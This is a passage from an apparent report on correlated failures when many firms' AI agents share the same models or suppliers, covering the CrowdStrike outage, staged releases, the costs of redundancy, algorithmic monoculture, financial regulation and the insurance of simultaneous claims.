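Separating agents doesn't help when one supplier sends the same fault to all of them. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a small update to its Windows software that crashed the computers that installed it. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company corrected the update 78 minutes later. Teiss' *CrowdStrike Implements Changes Following July Outage Incident* reports that by then the update had disabled more than 8.5 million devices, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Geller, of Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

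The update contained rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the last input, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The program that checked rules before release had missed the problem because it was also written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's tests had missed it because they, like the earlier rules, accepted any value for the last input.

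Each computer downloaded the file from CrowdStrike, not from another computer, so isolating a firm's computers from each other would not have protected them. Diversity did help, because computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file. Correcting the update couldn't repair machines that had already crashed, and Schmidt (2025) recalls in *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* that many needed manual work on site.

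CrowdStrike already released new program code in phases, but not these detection rules, which it updated 10 to 12 times a day. Adam Meyers, a senior executive, later told a congressional committee that the company now treats the rules as code, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Firms that run agents could easily make the same mistake by testing a new model for weeks but changing a prompt, price list or list of approved suppliers for every agent at once.

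### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike now tests each set of rules on a small group of computers before releasing it to successively larger groups. If it had first sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines and waited for crash reports, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can also stay on a chosen version of the rules or schedule later updates for critical systems, and that the software can detect repeated crashes and switch a computer into a safe mode. The company doesn't say how many faulty updates the gradual releases have caught. Microsoft now also requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

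The first ring has to resemble the rest. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, makes this point about location and hardware in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. Microsoft also suggests putting less valuable machines in the early rings, but if those machines do simpler work, they may not resemble the rest. The pet-shop chain should therefore start with a few small shops that sell the full range and use all the main suppliers.

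A slight decline in an agent's accuracy is much harder to notice than a crash. Suppose an update raises an agent's error rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the chain would have to check about 2,300 decisions by the new version and as many by the old. If the chain tries the update in two shops first, they might take weeks to make that many decisions, and the other shops would go without the update in the meantime. For an urgent security fix, the chain may have to accept a shorter trial.

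Nagaraj and Lee's result on shared models shows how much releasing updates in stages can reduce harm. Suppose ordinary faults cause each agent an average of 0.15 units of harm per period. In 3% of periods the shared model also fails, which causes every agent one more unit. The average harm per agent is then 0.18. Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger of bad periods by the average harm in the worst 5% of periods. In a large fleet, the ordinary faults average out at 0.15 per agent, and the shared model fails in three-fifths of those worst periods, so the result is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. Adding agents can't reduce the 0.6, which is a risk floor. If the failures came from updates and the firm stopped each faulty update after it had reached only a tenth of the agents, the 0.6 would fall to 0.06.

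The floor depends on how many agents the shared failure reaches and how badly it affects them. A real model update might harm only agents that do a certain kind of task, making the floor lower than in this example. But using different models may not remove the floor entirely. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they rely on one another more under stress. In their example, agents pass on 10% of the average harm around them in calm periods and 60% under stress, which raises the harm per agent from 0.17 to 0.375 across the whole fleet at once. They present the idea that reliance increases under stress as a conjecture.

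### What separation and variety cost

The links that spread errors between agents also carry corrections and useful news. If a retail chain holds every message between regions for an hour of checks, a warning about contaminated cat food arrives an hour late. The chain could instead let agents stop selling a product as soon as another agent warns them, since that is easy to reverse, and require a check before they start buying one.

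Niu and colleagues quantify this conflict. In their model of 32 agents, each agent alone is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. To be right 90% of the time, it needs at least 16 neighbours. If agents accept a third of the errors that reach them, a network with 16 to 24 links per agent is both accurate enough and below the threshold at which errors spread. If they accept two-thirds, no network meets both conditions. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. When agents share mistakes, as they do in practice, extra neighbours improve accuracy less but can still spread errors.

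Suppose the firm in the earlier example moves half of its agents from the shared model, which fails in 3% of periods, to a second model that fails just as often but independently. All the agents then fail together in only 0.09% of periods, but half of them fail in 5.8%. The average harm in the worst 5% of periods falls only from 0.75 to 0.66, although in the worst 1% it falls from 1.15 to about 0.70. The firm also has two models to test and update, and more points of entry to defend against attackers. The change is worthwhile if either half can handle the essential orders alone. If one model has to approve the other's orders, purchasing stops nearly twice as often as before.

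## Weighing resilience against efficiency

A firm pays for a backup every year, even if the outage it guards against never happens. If the outage does happen, much of the benefit goes to the firm's customers and partners, who paid nothing towards the backup. The sensible choice for one firm can therefore differ from the sensible choice for everyone.

### What redundancy and diversity cost

The most visible cost is idle capacity. In the earlier example of three providers, the two smaller ones would need 40% more capacity to cover the loss of the largest, and their customers would pay for it.

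Security and legal work also grows with each provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) lists a separate security review, data agreement and differently organised set of model documents for every AI company that a firm buys from. These items grow only in proportion to the number of providers, although Costa argues that they multiply the burden. Testing can grow faster, because a firm with two main models and three possible backups has six combinations to rehearse. Costa also reports that 79% of firms overran their AI budgets in the past year. The main reason given is that providers charge by the amount of text processed, which is hard to predict even with one provider, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of adding a second.

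Many large firms already pay for several providers. In a January 2026 survey of 100 executives that Costa cites, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% in mid-2025. One reason is that different models are good at different work. Harvey, a legal AI company, relied on OpenAI until its own tests found Google's Gemini strongest at drafting and an OpenAI model strongest at pre-trial analysis. But a firm that uses several models may still have no backup. If a law firm drafts with one model and analyses with another, drafting stops when the first model fails, unless somebody has tested the second on drafting. Few firms have practice at moving work between providers, since only 11% of teams in another survey changed provider within a year. These surveys come from venture capital firms that invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, so the percentages are rough.

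Software that switches between models may also need extra work. According to Pandey and Singh, popular products such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter don't rebuild the conversation behind a request, so the firm's own software has to supply it.

Cheaper models sometimes perform as well as expensive ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on strategic decisions. Each trial cost about $0.153 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.005 with models from Mistral and Alibaba, a thirty-fold gap, with no detectable difference in strategic skill. The models may differ more on long tasks that use many tools. In *Cognibit* (2026), which tested a matchmaking app, GPT-4o scored 0.687 for the precision of its top five suggestions and cost $0.18 a match. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.621 for $0.011, and a fixed template scored 0.389 at no cost. Those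 models are old and the test covered only 100 simulated conversations, but it is plausible that the second-best option can be nearly as good and far cheaper, while the simplest fallback is much worse.

The harm a weaker model does depends mainly on how often the firm uses it. Suppose a firm makes 2,000 payments a day, spread over 24 hours. Its main agent mishandles 1% of them and its backup 2%.

| How the firm uses the backup | Payments through the backup in a year | Extra errors in a year |
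|---|---|---|
| Only during ten hours of outages | About 830 | 8 |
| For a tenth of the work every day | 73,000 | 730 |
| For half of the work every day | 365,000 | 3,650 |

Giving the backup a tenth of the work is a good way to find its faults early, but here it adds more than 700 errors a year. The firm could send the backup only easy payments, but would then learn less about how it handles hard ones.

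Checking also slows decisions. If two agents disagree on 1.8% of those payments, a clerk has 36 disagreements to resolve each day, which takes over an hour at two minutes each. A disputed payment that arrives in the evening may wait until morning.

### When a backup pays for society but not for the firm

Suppose a backup costs £100,000 a year and would prevent ten hours of outages. Each hour costs the firm £8,000 and its customers another £4,000.

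| | Firm alone | Firm and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided in ten hours | £80,000 | £120,000 |
| Net gain after paying for the backup | −£20,000 | £20,000 |
| Losses avoided if 30% of outages also hit the backup | £56,000 | £84,000 |
| Net gain in that case | −£44,000 | −£16,000 |

The firm declines the backup, although it would save the firm and its customers together more than it costs. But if 30% of the outages also hit the backup, it would save them less than it costs, so declining is the right choice for the group. The backup is worth buying for the group only if less than a sixth of the outages (about 17%) hit it too. Reducing that share from 30% to 10% would avoid another £24,000 of losses a year, so moving the backup to a different cloud region could make it worth buying.

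In principle, the customers could pay the firm £30,000 a year towards a backup that never fails at the same time as the main agent, and each side would be £10,000 better off. Such a deal is hard to arrange when thousands of customers each lose a few pounds. They can't easily tell whether a backup works, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Some of the profit a firm loses in an outage may go to its competitors, and that part isn't a loss to society. If competitors pick up half of the firm's £8,000 hourly loss as profit, everyone's combined loss is £8,000 an hour, not £12,000, and even a fully independent backup isn't worth £100,000. But if the competitors all depend on the same failed supplier, they can't pick up the business, and the sales may be lost altogether. The same backup is therefore worth more to society in a correlated outage than in an isolated one.

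### Why firms settle on the same model

Each firm wants the most accurate model it can afford, and for many firms that is the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that choosing the same model can lower the total benefit even if nothing breaks down. In the paper's example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm. The recruiters err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

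For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires. It uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models the paper covers, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.

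| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and get 61.8 each. They would each get 62.1 if both used their own recruiters.

The loss comes from the second hire. When the firms share a ranking, whichever hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. A separate recruiter judges the remaining candidates independently and may favour a good one whom the algorithm ranked too low. A firm that switches to the algorithm also takes the best candidate more often, which leaves its competitor with a weaker pool.

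Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be worth more on average than its runner-up. Second, a firm that hires after a competitor must do better when that competitor is less accurate.

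The loss in the example is only about half of one percent, and it disappears when the algorithm is clearly better. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 64% of the time, two firms sharing it would get 63.5 each. The argument also applies only when firms compete for something scarce, such as job applicants or reliable borrowers. It doesn't apply when two pet-shop chains check their own invoices, because one chain's correct decision takes nothing from the other.

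*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss when each firm chooses for itself. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) With any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms together get at least half of the best possible total value. The researchers find this reassuring. The bound does rule out a collapse, but it allows a loss of up to half and doesn't show that the usual loss is small.

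The proof also requires each source of advice to be more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. Applicants who learn to write CVs that one popular model ranks highly could break this condition. The guarantee weakens as such bias grows and disappears if the bias is unlimited.

### Banks that become alike by diversifying

Firms can also become alike by trying to be safe. Suppose two banks can lend to homeowners or to farmers. Each year, each market has an 8% chance of a moderate slump and a 2% chance of a severe one, and the two markets are independent. A bank that lends in only one market fails if that market has a slump of either kind. A bank that divides its loans equally survives one moderate slump, but fails if either market has a severe slump or both have moderate ones.

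| | Each bank lends in a different market | Both banks divide their loans equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Each bank is much safer if it divides its loans, but then both banks fail together or not at all. If it costs society £10 million when one bank fails and £20 million when both fail, dividing the loans is better overall. It becomes worse once the cost of both failing exceeds £50 million, five times the cost of a single failure.

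Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, concludes that when crises cost more than the individual failures in them would separately, full diversification is undesirable and the best amount may be very low. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, found that how much risk banks carry and how much they differ from one another explain most of the expected cost of multiple failures in their model systems. They suggest encouraging banks to diversify in different ways.

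Firms that split their agents' work between the same two leading models are in a similar position if they can't operate without both. A firm with a standby that can take over all the work is not, unless so many other firms have chosen the same standby that it lacks the capacity to serve them all.

### Why connected firms do too little

Even a careful firm has little reason to pay to protect others. Nagaraj and Lee examine firms whose faults can spread through a network. Each firm chooses a level of prevention, and each additional unit costs more than the last. The firm counts the harm to itself, including harm from its own faults that return through its partners, but ignores the harm to everyone else.

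Suppose a wholesaler's agents send data to five hospitals, each link passes on a tenth of the wholesaler's risk, and none comes back. Each unit of risk at the wholesaler then causes 1.5 units across the network (1 + 5 × 0.1). With the costs Nagaraj and Lee assume, the best level of prevention for the network is 1.5 times the level the wholesaler would choose. The multiple rises to 1.7 if each hospital also sends data to four other firms at the same rate, and it is 1 for a firm that sends no data. The best-connected firms therefore fall furthest short of the level that is best for the network.

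In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what other firms do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that talks among firms would not solve the problem, because each is already doing what suits it best. This conclusion depends on how they add up risks. If a firm's precautions are worth more when its partners are careful too, firms may all be waiting for one another, and an agreement to act together could help. Partners could also pay the wholesaler to do more, which would work in either case.

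### AI adoption and market depth

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates that widespread use of AI makes losses in the worst market episodes 18% to 54% larger. This range comes from a model, not from a comparison of actual losses.

In the model, investment firms choose between AI and human judgement, and AI becomes more attractive as more firms adopt it. When many firms trade on a prediction, it partly comes true, and trading the same way as other firms is cheaper. Managers who depart from the crowd and then do badly may also lose their jobs. When these pressures are moderate, the market can settle at either low or high adoption. If the fear of dismissal passes a critical point, low adoption is no longer stable and firms suddenly switch to AI. Human analysts then lose their skills through disuse, so returning the pressure to its old level doesn't bring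 human judgement back. In a simulation, the shift to AI took about eight years and the return more than fifteen.

Meng and Chen calculate the amplification of losses as

1 / (1 − r), where r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly mistaken prices affect the real value of companies, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. The estimates are 0.70 for φ, 0.60 for ρ, 0.28 for β and 0.15 to 0.35 for r, so 1/(1 − r) ranges from 1.18 to 1.54.

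The data come from Form 13F, on which large US investment managers report their shareholdings every quarter. The main comparison is between managers' portfolios from 2013 to 2016 and those from late 2016 to 2022.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Average similarity between two portfolios rose from 0.089 to 0.100, where 0 means no shared holdings and 1 means identical proportions | Observed |
| Overlap among the ten largest holdings rose from 37.7% to 51.9% | Observed |
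| AI adoption contributed to the rise | Statistical inference, which Meng and Chen call suggestive |
| 70% of institutions use AI | Inferred from the rise in similarity, not from a count of users |
| The worst losses are 18% to 54% larger | Calculated from the model |

Portfolios became more alike, but this could have other causes, such as index investing or the growth of a few very large technology companies. Meng and Chen try to control for these but acknowledge that they can't exclude every alternative. Their main comparison ends in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show how language-model agents have affected markets. In their simulation, adoption that started at 10% levelled off at about 40%, well below the 70% on which the headline range is based.

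The formula also contradicts Meng and Chen's claim that AI erodes market depth, meaning the amount people can trade without moving the price much. λ′ measures how far an order moves the price, which is the opposite of depth, and AI adoption lowers it in their model. The market therefore becomes deeper by their own definition, and r rises only because λ′ is in the denominator. In the earlier example of the sixty investors, orders that moved the price less would have weakened the chain of sales. The concern about many firms adopting similar AI doesn't depend on this formula, but the 18–54% range does, so that range is not a sound basis for deciding how much diversity to pay for.

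### The case for one good system

A single system can make fewer mistakes than several different ones. In the programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, the best model alone was slightly more reliable than the best pair. A shared system is also easier to inspect thoroughly. Suppose a sector can run 5,000 test cases and a fault appears in one case in a thousand. If everyone uses one model, the tests have a 99.3% chance of triggering the fault. If the sector divides the cases equally among five models, each gets 1,000, and the chance of triggering a similar fault in a given model falls to 63%.

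Repairs can also be faster, because one supplier can fix the system for everybody. CrowdStrike corrected its faulty update within 78 minutes, but it sent the correction through the same channel that had spread the fault.

A shared model may be closely inspected, but it also faces more determined attackers. Nagaraj and Lee show that it becomes a more attractive target as its users increase. For example, if attacking the shared model costs £900,000 more than attacking one firm, and each affected firm is worth £3,000 to the attacker, the shared model is the better target once it has more than about 300 users. Strengthening its security raises that number by making it more expensive to attack.

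Whether a sector should standardise depends largely on how much worse it is for everyone to fail at once. Suppose 100 firms use a model that fails on 1% of days. Over 100 days, they lose 100 firm-days of work, all on the same day. If they instead split evenly across five models that each fail on 1.5% of days, they lose 150 firm-days, usually 20 firms at a time. Diversity is then worthwhile only if a firm-day lost when everyone is down does more than 1.5 times as much harm as one lost when only 20 firms are.

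The ratio could be far higher than 1.5 for hospitals, because a hospital that can't treat its patients normally sends them to another. It could even be below 1 for accountants filing tax returns, because the tax office might extend the deadline after a general failure but not after one that affects only a few firms.

Standardisation is better when the common system is clearly more accurate, its faults show quickly, and users can wait or undo the damage. Diversity is better when the alternatives are nearly as good, mistakes can stay hidden, and firms rely on one another in an emergency or compete for the same scarce resources. A sector can also standardise some parts and vary others. For instance, if all suppliers accept orders in the same format, firms can still use different models and data, and can switch models more cheaply.

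### Choosing by kind of task

A firm can decide how much to spend on resilience for each task by asking whether someone could still undo a mistake when it was discovered, whether the task could wait out an outage of several hours, and whether many other organisations would lose the same function at the same time.

| Can someone undo it? | Can it wait? | Would many others lose it too? | Sensible protection | Example |
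|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | One good model and a safe stop | Restocking toys |
| Yes | No | No | A standby in a separate failure domain | Answering customers about today's deliveries |
| No | Yes | No | A check by a different method, and a delay before the action | Paying a new supplier |
| No | No | No | Fixed limits, a rule-based program for routine cases and a trained person on call | Dispensing medicines at one hospital |
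| Yes | Yes | Yes | A common model, with updates released in stages | Sorting invoices into tax categories |
| Yes | No | Yes | Different providers across the sector, with reserved capacity | Planning food deliveries to supermarkets |
| No | Yes | Yes | Different models and data across the sector, and independent checks | Granting mortgages |
| No | No | Yes | Different methods, spare capacity and staff who can take over | Sending urgent payments between banks |

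A firm deciding whether to keep a backup can reasonably go by its own costs and benefits if a failure would affect few others and its customers can go elsewhere. If many others would lose the same function too, the decision also has to count their losses, which may justify a backup that no single firm would buy.

The pet-shop chain can leave most of its orders to one model, because the shops can go two days without ordering and can return surplus stock. It should spend the savings on checking new suppliers and changed bank details. Its wholesaler may need to move up the table as it grows. An ordering agent that serves three chains can stop for an afternoon without much harm. If it grows to serve half the country's pet shops and vets, an afternoon's failure could leave many animals without medicine if no other supplier has enough in stock.

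## Setting rules and insurance for shared failures

A firm can choose its own backup provider but can't see which ones other firms have chosen, whereas a regulator can if it has the power to ask. Suppose ten banks each send 10 units of work to a main AI provider and have a contract with a second one as a backup.

| Main provider | Backup | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6 |
| A | C | 1 |
| B | A | 2 |
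| C | A | 1 |

Every bank has two suppliers and would probably pass an inspection. But if A stops, six banks will turn to B with a total of 60 units of work. If B has 25 units of spare capacity, it can do less than half of that work. The regulator can find this problem by adding up the ten banks' records. It can then ask B how much emergency capacity it has promised, and to whom, or ask some of the banks to choose C instead.

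Governments can also give a regulator powers that customers lack, such as making suppliers disclose what they rely on, inspecting them, making competitors rehearse for failures together and limiting how much of a sector depends on one company. A stock exchange can impose some of these requirements on its members through its membership rules. The most developed rules so far are in finance.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

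The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), released for consultation on 10 June 2026, proposes 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The last practice deals with outside suppliers. Firms should check a supplier before signing a contract, and the contract should give them rights to information and audits and cover continuity and termination. They should also record their exposure to AI providers and to those providers' own suppliers. For instance, a firm might ask how a provider has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy.

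The board wants firms to have an exit plan for important and risky uses, which may involve switching to another provider or having staff do the work by hand. Data should be portable so that the firm can switch. If a supplier won't disclose enough, the firm should compensate by testing more, having people supervise the system more closely or limiting it to low-risk tasks, and it may have to do without that supplier. The board also describes large banks that read their vendors' release notes to catch new AI features they haven't approved, which is an easy way to keep a dependency map current.

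All this would help a single bank, but under the practice each firm manages only its own concentration, so the six banks that all chose B could each comply in full. Firms also don't have to check whether an alternative provider's model makes the same mistakes.

The final version appeared on 15 October. It still has 12 voluntary practices, with additions on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports two main changes on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and the board dropped a guideline that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected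 ways.

Correlated failure is another reason to drop the comparison between agents and employees. A manager who thinks of ten agents as ten employees will expect ten separate judgements, and ten copies of one model don't provide them. The approval triggers are useful but could create a bottleneck. If every bank's agents must ask a person before making unusually large payments, a market shock will fill every bank's approval queue in the same hour. Firms should therefore test the triggers with the number of requests they would expect during such a shock.

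Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, told the board that the practices were comprehensive and generally clear. Because they are voluntary, a small insurer can ignore advice meant for a global bank, and the board can revise them quickly as the technology changes. But this is also their weakness, since a firm that gains little from protecting its customers and partners has little reason to follow them.

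### Supervising suppliers directly

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set binding rules since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and submit it to their national authority. The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how widely a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it is to replace.

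One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer can't force the supplier to follow a recommendation. The supplier may explain why it refuses, and as a last resort national authorities can tell financial firms to suspend or stop their use of the service. This is hard to do when firms can't easily replace the supplier, and that difficulty is one of the reasons for supervising it.

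The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It has 19 names.

| Main business | Suppliers on the first EU list |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres and telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion (Digital Realty), Orange |
| Technology services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
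| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list of supervised suppliers did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops leading models, but the entry on the list is its cloud subsidiary. So when a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the company that runs the computers is supervised but the company that makes the model is not. The overseer can ask Amazon what happens if a cloud region fails, but it has no comparable power to ask Anthropic how it tests a new version before thousands of agents start using it.

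In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the services that matter to the system, investigate the supplier and give it directions. A designated supplier must report serious incidents, test how it would cope with severe disruption and assess its own compliance. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, which meant the rules did not yet apply to any cloud company or AI provider.

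Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make the legal case for extending regulation further up the supply chain. Regulators normally hold a bank responsible because it knows the risks of its business and can control them. With an AI agent, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. Companies in between may have adapted the model, and each may withhold what it knows or not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when the parts of the system interact, so nobody could have disclosed them in advance.

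Reed and colleagues would leave the bank with the main responsibility but give suppliers a share based on how much they contribute to a risk and how able they are to prevent it. Microsoft, which is on the EU's list, funded the research. It isn't obvious which way the funding would bias the result, because a supplier benefits from leaving the main burden with the customer but not from bringing suppliers under regulation.

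Direct supervision works best for faults inside one supplier. An inspector can check whether a provider releases updates in stages or has spare capacity in another region. But inspecting OpenAI and then Anthropic would not show that both companies' models accept the same forged letterhead unless someone compared the models.

### Rehearsing as a sector

The Financial Stability Board also wants firms to explore joint scenario tests and sector exercises with AI providers, and notes that suppliers that authorities supervise directly may have to take part in joint incident exercises. It gives no example of a completed exercise that simulated an AI provider's failure, so it has no findings on how such a failure would unfold. The outages of 3 September are probably the closest thing to a test so far, but no authority collected every firm's results.

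A first exercise could be cheap and take one day. The regulator tells the ten banks that provider A is down. Each bank reports which tasks it would stop, where it would send the rest and how many units of work it would send each minute. The regulator adds up the demand on B and C and asks both how much they could accept. Then it announces that B has slowed down, and the banks answer again. The exercise would expose the shortage in the opening example without touching a live system.

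But a paper exercise tests only what people say they would do. *Response to Consultation*, by EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI risks, points to a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. A second exercise should therefore send real test traffic to the backups, at a quiet time and with B's agreement. The banks would have to send it simultaneously, since B may cope with six separate drills but fail when they coincide.

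The exercise should include at least one fault that doesn't stop any system from running. The regulator could put a false exchange rate in a test copy of a data feed that several banks share, and measure how long it takes a bank to notice, tell the others and halt the affected payments. The outcome of such a failure depends mostly on communication. The first bank to notice may stay silent to protect its reputation, so banks need a confidential way to report near misses. The Financial Stability Board recommends sharing information on AI incidents and near misses through secure channels.

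### Proposals that go further

**Auditing how alike deployed agents are.** A regulator could give the same cases to every lender's agent and record where the agents make the same mistake. Suppose twenty lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, ten or more lenders would reject the same good applicant about once in 90 million cases, so one such case in a test of a thousand would be strong evidence of a shared weakness, though not of its cause. No lender could run this audit alone because it can't test its competitors' agents.

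The main objection is that publishing the results would be dangerous, because thieves could use a list of forged documents that fool most banks. Keeping the list secret protects the banks but makes the audit hard for outsiders to check, and developers may still tune their agents to any cases that leak. The regulator would also have to count only shared errors, or it would penalise lenders whose agents gave the same correct answer.

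**Disclosing the model beneath a product.** Many products carry their own brand but run on another company's model. If vendors had to name the model and version, a buyer could avoid choosing a backup that runs on the same one. Vendors worry that such disclosure would help rivals and attackers, but the regulator could address most of these concerns by keeping a confidential register and telling buyers only whether two products share a base model.

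The register would need frequent updates because vendors can change versions without renaming the product. It would also miss shared behaviors that two models learned separately from similar training data. Disclosure would still be worthwhile because it takes little effort.

**Making agents portable.** A common format for records, instructions and tool calls would let firms switch providers in minutes instead of days. But because all firms could switch that quickly, the rush to the second-largest provider when one fails would also come sooner. If the whole sector used the same free software to read the format, a bug in that software would become a new common cause of failure. Regulators could reduce this danger by specifying the format and letting firms use different software to read it. They should also require providers to refuse excess work cleanly, so that the rush doesn't bring them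 down.

A standard format can move an agent's data but not its behaviour, so a portable agent still needs testing on its backup.

**Limiting concentration.** A regulator could forbid any provider from carrying more than, say, 30% of a sector's critical work. The other providers could then cover the loss of any one while normally running at up to 70% of capacity, compared with 50% when one provider has half of the work. The cap needs at least four capable providers, because three could carry at most 90% of the work.

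One objection to a cap is that it would push some firms onto worse models. If the fourth-best model makes twice as many errors, its customers would face more mistakes every day so that the sector could be more resilient. A cap also does little about mistakes that different models share. It is also hard to decide what the 30% should measure, because a provider that handles 10% of requests may handle most of the urgent payments. A charge that rises with a provider's share of critical work would be more flexible than a ban and could fund spare capacity elsewhere, but the regulator would still have to measure that share.

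A government or an industry body could keep computers and a model in reserve to take over essential work in an emergency. Sharing a reserve is cheap only if its users need it at different times. Suppose ten hospitals each lose their scheduling agent 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, a reserve big enough for two hospitals falls short only about 0.01% of the time. If all ten hospitals use the same model, the reserve falls short whenever that model fails, which is 1% of the time, and it would have to be five times as large to cover them all.

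A single fault could also disable the reserve for every hospital, and having the reserve might encourage hospitals to neglect their own backups. It is easiest to justify if it covers only a short list of tasks that a simple program can do, and if each hospital must still show that it can work by hand for the first few hours of a failure.

A more general objection to all of these rules is that they can make firms more alike. If a regulator requires every bank to have an approved backup but approves only two, most banks will probably choose the cheaper one. Expensive certification favours the largest suppliers, and an official test can lead every developer to fix the same weaknesses and overlook the same others. Even a sensible safety rule can make agents act at the same time if they all have to stop at the same price or ask for approval at the same amount.

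The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a method. A rule that banks must resume urgent payments within four hours lets one bank use a second model, another a rule-based program and a third its staff. The regulator can then review their choices and intervene if nearly all of them are the same. This takes more work than checking for an approved product, and small firms may prefer to be told what to buy.

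### Why simultaneous claims are hard to insure

Insurance can keep a firm solvent while it recovers from a failed service, though it can't restore the service. It works by pooling risk, so many customers each pay a little and the insurer compensates the few who suffer a loss. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million because an agent fails. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or £10 million, whether or not the failures are independent, but if they are correlated, it has to be able to survive a year with far more claims.

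| | Failures independent | A tenth of failures shared by all | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims in a year | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| A very bad year | £21 million | About £1 billion | £1 billion |
| How often | Claims exceed this less than once in 1,000 years | About once in 1,000 years | About once in 100 years |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | £11 million | About £990 million | £990 million |
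| Premium for each firm | £10,550 | About £59,500 | £59,500 |

The premium covers average claims plus a 5% yearly return for the investors who supply the capital, but not running costs. If a tenth of failures are shared, cover becomes more than five times as expensive, because the insurer must hold enough money for the year when everyone claims. If it holds less, it goes bankrupt in that year, leaving its customers uninsured against the disaster they feared most.

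An insurer can't protect itself against shared failures by attracting more customers. When customers fail independently, a larger pool makes the yearly total of claims more predictable relative to its size, but a failure that hits every customer costs twice as much with 2,000 customers as with 1,000. Insurers call this accumulation risk. They manage it for hurricanes by insuring buildings in different regions, but customers in different countries and industries may all use the same AI model.

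An insurer can also limit what it pays for shared failures. With a cap of £100,000 per policy, the insurer in the middle column needs about £100 million of extra capital and can charge a premium of about £14,100. If it excludes shared failures, the premium falls to about £9,600. Either way, the firm bears most or all of its loss in a year when its customers, suppliers and bank are in trouble too.

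### Cover for AI agents in 2026

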